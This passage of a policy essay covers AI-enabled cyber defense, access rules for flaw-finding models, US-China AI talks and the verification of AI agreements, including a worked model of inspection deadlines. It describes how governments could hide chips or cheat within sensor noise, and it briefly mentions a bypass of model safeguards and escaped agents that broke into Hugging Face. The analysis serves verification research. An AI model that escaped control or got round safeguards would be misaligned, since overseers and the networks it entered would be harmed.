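If only the attacker has defenses, they make attacking more attractive, as critics of missile shields feared. If both countries have them, attacking is a bad idea again, and now even for a government sure of escaping blame. Suppose preparing an attack also uses up 10 units. Such a government would still gain 40 by attacking an unprotected rival, but it would lose 5 by attacking a protected one.

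The risky period is the years when one country has finished its defenses and the other hasn't. Mazarr proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI development. That promise would not cover a power grid, but a similar one about civilian infrastructure would be most useful during those years.

Some defenses worry rivals less than others. Protecting a nuclear command network resembles hiding a submarine, since it preserves one side's ability to retaliate without blocking the other's. Secretly vaccinating an army against an engineered virus resembles building a missile shield, because it is mainly useful to whoever plans to release the virus. Vaccinating the army openly and offering the vaccine to other countries would be less worrying.

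### Who gets the models that find flaws

Sharing AI tools is harder than sharing filters or vaccines, because a model that finds software flaws to fix can also find them to attack. A request to check a pump controller's software for memory errors looks the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it. Even a request for a working attack can be innocent, since maintainers often want proof that a flaw is real. AI companies have therefore started to judge the person asking as well as the request.

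Anthropic chose its first Glasswing partners because many other organizations depend on their software, so a repair at one firm protects its customers too. Its Cyber Verification Program lets other security professionals use its public models without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber similarly relaxes restrictions for defenders whose identity the company has checked. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to give more defenders looser settings through its Daybreak program.

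These rules favor large software makers and established security professionals in countries friendly to the United States. Anthropic bars firms under Chinese or Russian control, and in May it planned to find further Glasswing partners with the help of the American and allied governments. A hospital in a poor country may run the same programs as an American one, but it doesn't maintain any of them, so by Anthropic's reasoning it would have little claim to early access and has to wait for the patches. Mosk found that Chinese firms' disclosures lagged after the launch, which suggests that exclusion set them back, though other things could explain part of the gap.

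Even admitted firms can lose access. According to Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology program, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 after reports of a way around their safeguards, then lifted the restrictions 18 days later. A foreign utility that relied on those models for security would have needed other protection during that time, and a rival government would be very unlikely to rely on such a supplier.

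### Sharing the results instead of the model

Rivals can benefit from a model's defensive work without having the model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source encryption library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it, and a Chinese bank that installs the new version gets the same protection as an American one, without Anthropic having to trust it with the model.

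This works only for software that both countries use. Nobody with access to Mythos Preview has a reason to search a program that only Chinese utilities run, and the program's owners probably wouldn't send its code to an American company.

Recipients also have to trust the patch. Anyone can read an open-source fix, but reading it isn't always enough to find a backdoor. In 2024, a contributor who had spent about two years winning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, put a backdoor in a new version. A Microsoft engineer caught it after noticing that logins were taking half a second too long. A formal proof would help, although one that covered only memory errors wouldn't rule out every kind of backdoor.

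Governments may not want to share software flaws, because they lose a way to attack with each one they disclose. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a Windows flaw for years before hackers published its tool for exploiting it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many computers still lacked it in May, when ransomware that the US and British governments blamed on North Korea used the flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts. Since 2021, China has required firms to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, usually before a patch exists, so an American researcher who warns a Chinese firm should assume that the Chinese government will find out too. A finished patch reveals less than a warning, though attackers can still work backward from the patch to the flaw.

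Outbreak data has already crossed between rivals. The genome that Moderna used to design its Covid vaccine came from a laboratory in Shanghai. But countries that share data want something in return. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO) because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that most Indonesians couldn't afford. A 2011 deal settled the dispute by having companies that use the samples contribute money, vaccines or other help. WHO members adopted a broader pandemic agreement in 2025 but left the rules on exchanging samples and benefits for later negotiation. Sharing a genome carries some risk because it can help someone build the virus, but scientists need it to design vaccines and tests.

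Masks and air filters are the easiest defenses to share, since they are of little use in designing a weapon. The obstacle is scarcity. By April 2020, 80 countries and territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other medical supplies. A promise to share respirators in an emergency is therefore unreliable, but export restrictions can't block respirators already stored in a poorer country. Former enemies have shared protective equipment before. From 1991, the United States paid for armored blankets, safer railcars and better storage to protect Russia's nuclear weapons from theft and accidents, and none of it made an attack on either country easier.

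An international body could also offer the model's work as a service. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan so that countries cut off from their usual supplier can keep their power stations running without building enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs. Similarly, the body could run a strong model on code that governments submit and return only the repairs. Many governments would refuse to submit the software behind their power grids, so open-source code, which is already public, would be a more realistic start.

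### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

By early September 2026, Washington had floated asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). That idea came fairly close to shared defense.

The formal proposal was narrower. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested on September 20 that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He described this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. The US refused to discuss its export controls on AI chips, the subject China most wanted to reopen.

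When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next session would be in November.

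An incident channel could prevent an accidental war. If escaped agents like those that broke into Hugging Face got into a Chinese power company, Washington could use the channel to explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. Beijing would still have to believe this, and the channel wouldn't repair the company's network. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an incident and who will sit at each end of the channel.

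Later rounds might get closer to that. Bessent mentioned the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside government as a possible topic, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Neither government wants terrorists to have such weapons, so sharing outbreak warnings or DNA screening methods would give away little that either needs against the other.

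Trump was blunter about the limits, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. Bessent had expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Two days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve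 humans, Bessent says*. The restrictions aim to slow Chinese AI, but they also make it harder for Chinese defenders to make up for weaker models by running them more.

Bessent also said that America's AI companies had to keep their lead because "they are our shield against SI", quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Reagan offered to share his missile shield, but the shield Bessent describes is a lead over rivals, which the United States would lose by sharing it. Neither government has announced a plan to exchange patches, outbreak data or protective equipment as part of the dialogue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that any kind of AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

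### How widely to release the models

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives selected defenders time to repair some software flaws before attackers have the same tools. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing models like Mythos Preview, and that releasing one without such safeguards would let almost anyone exploit flawed software cheaply. A company that restricts access can also widen it later, but it can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

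How much a head start helps depends on how quickly people install repairs. If half of the remaining unrepaired systems are repaired every 38 days, a six-month head start would be enough to repair about 96% of affected systems, but if that takes 358 days, it would be enough for only about 30%.

Aspen Digital argues for wider release because it expects attackers to have comparable tools soon, whatever American companies do. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was only months behind the leaders, and a joint British and American evaluation found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model released in July, was better at cyber tasks, though still well short of the best. Anyone can download models like these. The security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings with weaker commercial models by giving them a better *harness*, the software that connects a model to tools and memory. Defenders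 have more people and computing power than most attackers, and legitimate access to their own systems. Aspen Digital thinks restrictions waste those advantages, but it warns that releasing models without training people to check the results would mostly produce noise.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the firms that write the patches can get a short head start before a wide release. A permanent restriction is harder to defend, especially under an AI agreement. Suppose each side secretly builds a model six months ahead of the best American one, and Chinese utilities can use only models six months behind the best American one. American utilities would then face a covert lead of six months and Chinese utilities a lead of twelve, even though the agreement's rules were the same for both countries. China would have reason to demand stricter inspections than the United States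 did, or to keep a hidden project of its own.

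## How much resilience could relax verification

Utilities are exposed for longer when their best models trail a covert AI project's by a year rather than six months, so their government needs inspectors to find the project sooner. How much sooner also depends on how quickly the utilities install fixes. A simple calculation can combine the lag and the installation time, although its numbers are invented for illustration.

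### A deadline for inspectors

The exposure window is the covert lead plus the deployment lag. Suppose a country can bear a window of at most $W_{\max}$ months, because beyond that a rival would have so long to collect and use weaknesses that it might gain a decisive advantage. The hidden project starts level with the permitted models and gains $g$ months of lead for every month it goes undetected, so its lead after $t$ months is $gt$. The window reaches the limit when $gt + D = W_{\max}$. Inspectors therefore have to find the project within

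$$T = \frac{W_{\max} - D}{g}$$

months. If $W_{\max}$ is 12 and $g$ is 0.5, a country with a deployment lag of four months has 16 months to find the project. A country with a lag of ten months has only four.

The value of $g$ depends on the agreement and on the cheater. If an agreement freezes the permitted models and the hidden project advances as fast as the industry did before the freeze, $g$ is 1. If a chip shortage slows the project to half that speed, $g$ is 0.5. If the permitted models keep improving, $g$ is the hidden project's speed minus that of the permitted models.

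Inspectors can't be certain of finding anything by a deadline. If they have the same chance $p$ of finding the project each month, they find it in time with probability $1-(1-p)^T$, so a 90% chance of success requires

$$p = 1 - 0.1^{1/T}$$

The 90% target has a nuclear precedent. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency's modeling standards aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. The table shows the deadline and the monthly chance of detection needed when $W_{\max}$ is 12 months.

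| Lead gained per month of secret work | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a month | 32 months, 7% a month | 8 months, 25% a month |
| Half a month | 16 months, 13% a month | 4 months, 44% a month |
| One month | 8 months, 25% a month | 2 months, 68% a month |

If a violator gains half a month of lead each month, every month that utilities cut from the lag gives inspectors two more months to detect the violation. Inspectors with 16 months could make one thorough search every four months, each with a 44% chance of success. Inspectors with only four months would need to make an equally good search every month for the same overall chance.

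If the lag is as long as the window a country can bear, no verification is good enough, because the country is too exposed even if the rival has no lead. This may be true of some software, since firms need about 39 months to fix 90% of affected systems at the slowest repair rate described earlier.

Resilience can also raise $W_{\max}$. A country with spare transformers, offline backups and crews who can run pumps by hand could tolerate open weaknesses for longer, since each one would do less harm. If the limit rose from 12 months to 18, the country with the ten-month lag would have 16 months to find the project, the same as if it had instead cut its lag to four months.

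After finding a prohibited project, governments still need time to stop it. If they take two months to confirm a violation and act, the ten-month country has only two months left for the search and needs a 68% chance of finding the project each month instead of 44%. The four-month country needs 15% instead of 13%. A government prepared to sabotage a data center within days would lose less time. But Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative*, an essay in War on the Rocks, that finding a prohibited project after the cheater has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Defenders would still be behind the cheater until their own models caught up.

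### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that defenders eventually find every weakness the hidden model finds. If a hidden model can find a kind of flaw that no permitted model ever will, the window for that flaw never closes. Inspectors would have to find the project before the model gained that ability, and nobody could predict when that would happen.

The formula is also too pessimistic about some systems because it ignores defenses that don't depend on the attacker's model, such as formal proofs and manual controls. A country with such defenses on all its vital systems would have little need for a deadline. Most countries would have them on only some systems, so the deadline would depend on the slowest repairs among the systems that could decide a war.

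Research may speed up if the hidden model helps develop its successor. Suppose the project starts by gaining half a month of lead per month and that rate doubles every six months. The 16-month deadline then falls to about nine months, and the four-month deadline to a little over three. The better-defended country loses more time because it was relying on a longer search.

The assumption that inspectors are equally likely to find a site each month is also optimistic. A site they missed in January is probably well hidden, so they are more likely than average to miss it in February. If there is a 20% chance that a government has hidden its project from every available method, inspectors can't have more than an 80% chance of finding it, however long they search.

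The current competition gives only a rough idea of how long leads last. The best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones, and the gap on cyber tasks is four to seven months. With a seven-month lead, a four-month lag gives a window of 11 months, just inside the assumed limit, while a ten-month lag gives 17. But followers in an open race can study the leader's products and publications, which they couldn't do with a covert project. An agreement that froze the permitted models would stop defenders from catching up at all. The measured gaps also cover only released models, and developers may have stronger unreleased ones.

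### Finding a data center that nobody declared

Whether inspectors could achieve even a 13% chance each month depends mostly on how well a government can hide its chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Security features could record what each chip does, network taps could copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. The other layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

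Each layer, if fully built, could in principle verify compliance by itself. But a cheater would choose the kind of violation inspectors were least likely to notice, so Baker and colleagues judge the whole system by its weakest part. Random checks can be powerful inside a declared data center, but they can't reach an undeclared one. If 1% of the jobs in a declared center break the rules, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however many jobs the center runs.

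*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as dangerous projects need less computing. It uses data from Epoch AI, a research institute that searched permits, company documents and satellite images for large data centers and identified sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million with smaller or unknown owners, including 1.12 million attributed to China. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would need only about 2% of those 4.5 million. Epoch worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers should do much better.

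Satellites reliably find facilities that draw more than ten megawatts but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Ten megawatts supports about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but a cheater could divide the work among smaller clusters. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which draws about six megawatts. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips. Methods for training one model across distant sites are improving, and Scher and Thiergart don't expect a 30% increase in cost to deter a government.

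An agreement that forbids models above a fixed level of ability becomes harder to verify every year, even if nobody builds another chip, because better algorithms let developers train such models with fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years, close to the size of cluster that satellites may miss.

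A government might also hide its chips underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a training run on 100,000 H100s on the seabed would be technically feasible but very difficult, mainly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. Baker and colleagues add that few companies have built underwater data centers, so a government that hired one would give more people a chance to report it. Hiding the chips in an ordinary-looking industrial building would probably be easier.

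For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if this tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. A government that hid chips before then could keep using them but couldn't easily replace those that failed.

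People may be harder to hide than chips. Baker and colleagues count 287 credited contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose each person in a hidden project independently has a 0.05% chance of revealing it each month (an invented figure). If the team were the size of GPT-4's, inspectors would have about a 13% chance of learning of the project each month, roughly what they need when the lag is four months. When the lag is ten months, they would have the chance they need only if the team had at least about 1,150 people, almost as many as worked on Gemini.

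But a government could use a small, closely watched team. With 30 people, the monthly chance of detection falls to 1.5%, and inspectors would need almost 13 years to have a 90% chance of finding the project. Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of engineers such projects need, although people would probably still have to build and maintain the data centers.

A project could also gain its lead through secret research into better algorithms, which may need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, including ways to detect covert projects. It ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits, which is too rough for estimating the monthly chance of detection.

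### Violations too small to notice

A government could cheat inside a declared data center instead of building a hidden one. Baker and colleagues warn that verification methods based on sampling and approximation may not be able to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. If power sensors could estimate the work of a 100,000-chip data center only to within 5%, the operator could use 5,000 chips for forbidden work without producing a clear discrepancy. A government that did this at 20 such centers and linked them would have a 100,000-chip project.

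Inspectors of the monitoring devices face the same difficulty. In *Part III* of a series on tamper-resistant processors that would check what an AI chip does, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest extensively testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If a government has tampered with 1,000 devices, this has a 63% chance of catching at least one, but if it has tampered with 100, the chance is about 10%. Training a forbidden model would require compromising many devices, but stealing a finished model from a protected system might require compromising only one.

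Baker and colleagues think methods that measure chips from the outside suit agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing isn't a major concern. That probably means the early years of an agreement, before algorithms become much more efficient. These looser methods could remain suitable for longer if society becomes more resilient, because a cheater would then need more computing to do harm.

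By their reasoning, the extra margin could also disappear quickly. If better defenses tripled the computing needed to do serious harm, and algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the gain would last about a year. Governments would have to keep improving their defenses for the same inspections to remain adequate. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. They see its role as watching the newest models, so that people understand them and use them for defense before they spread.

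### What could be ready in time

Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could start counting chips at declared data centers within a year if governments let them in. Inspectors could also install cameras to check that nobody removes the chips. Chips that securely report their own location would take at least two years. A tamper-proof device fitted beside existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

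Scher and Thiergart made these estimates in November 2024, when most of the approaches they described still needed years of research. Little money had gone into that research. According to Baker and colleagues, funders gave $4.1 million in 2024 for work on one leading design for such devices and planned to spend another $2 million to $10 million on related research. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programs and interviews could start soonest, but that the technical layers could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

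*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the longest timetable. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that governments can train large models across many small data centers and that algorithms will improve rapidly. Under those assumptions, rules on data center computing aren't verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. That effort includes installing special-purpose hardware in data centers and building one data center that all sides trust to run checks without leaking secrets.

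Better defenses would also take years, so an agreement signed soon would begin with incomplete inspections and a long deployment lag. Wiesner's plan for nuclear disarmament could begin with light inspection because each side already had large forces that cheating could hardly threaten. AI defenses can't yet provide that protection. An AI agreement would therefore have to reverse the order, starting with the strictest inspections and loosening them only after each side had shown that it could repair its systems quickly.

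Governments could make up for immature technology by accepting more physical access. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors inside a data center can often replace devices that don't exist yet. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that switching off a facility and checking that it stays off already works as a last resort. Either option would be expensive for a country that relies on AI in its economy, and allowing foreign inspectors into data centers would also create a security risk.

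### When better inspection makes agreement harder

Governments struggled to balance inspection and secrecy long before AI. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspections would give each side a chance to spy. Daley explains that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

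Daley thinks the familiar problems of verification would make one another worse in an AI agreement. Checking whether a data center has trained a forbidden model may require learning how many chips it has, how they are connected and what work they do. That information also shows how quickly a country could expand its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support its military. A government that fears spying will share less of it, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home can use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Inspectors would need more access to meet that standard, so the government would have more reason to fear spying.

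AI can speed up this cycle. Better analysis helps inspectors detect cheating, but it also helps them learn other things from the same records, which they can store until a stronger model is available. Daley wants inspection systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the inspected government check what the inspectors collected and kept, but he isn't sure anyone can do this reliably against a hostile state. He also proposes that experts from both sides test inspection methods together before negotiating positions become fixed, as scientists did for two decades before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests.

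Resilience might slow the cycle, although Daley doesn't discuss it. A government with 16 months to find a hidden project could accept less detailed records, delivered less often, than a government with four. Domestic critics would have a weaker case for demanding more, since a missed violation would do less damage. Daley also points out that if a large enough lead gives its owner a lasting advantage, the country in front has no reason to accept monitoring. Defenses that made a lead less valuable could give that country less to lose by signing.

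But to convince a rival that it can safely accept looser inspections, a government may need to show how quickly its utilities and hospitals repair their systems, and that could reveal which ones are slow. A government whose repairs were slow would have reason to hide the fact and insist on strict inspection without explaining why. Its rival might then suspect it of using inspections to spy.

### Whether dangerous weapons got stricter inspections

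Past agreements offer some evidence on whether governments match inspections to the danger. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues), a study from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features, including the number of inspection methods, how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than treaties on low-risk ones, though there were many exceptions.

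| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | American and Soviet ground-launched missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear program | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological weapons | 18.82 |
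| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

The Biological Weapons Convention is the most troubling exception, because it covers some of the most dangerous weapons but scores close to the bottom. Open Skies scores higher than the average high-risk treaty. Wan and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to the politics of the negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict inspections of each other, while agreements among many countries had weaker rules even for equally dangerous weapons. The study came out of a two-day research event, and the scores depend on the weights the team chose, so small differences between treaties mean little.

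START I and New START complicate the idea that resilience would relax verification. They had the strictest inspections in the study, although both sides had submarines that made small violations harmless. The submarines made it safe to sign even though inspections might miss something, but they didn't lead the superpowers to inspect less. The Biological Weapons Convention had neither a standing inspection system nor a safeguard comparable to the submarines, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

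Like the nuclear treaties, an AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would have two powerful sides, each able to demand access, but the technology is harder to inspect. Daley draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognize, with fermenters, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI data centers between the two because they are easy to see but can do permitted and forbidden work on the same chips.

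Wan and colleagues expect oversight of advanced AI to rely on reporting requirements and inspections triggered by particular events, because deeper access to models and training data would be harder to arrange and justify. Such rules would probably miss more than New START's did, so AI defenses would have to neutralize larger violations than the submarines did.
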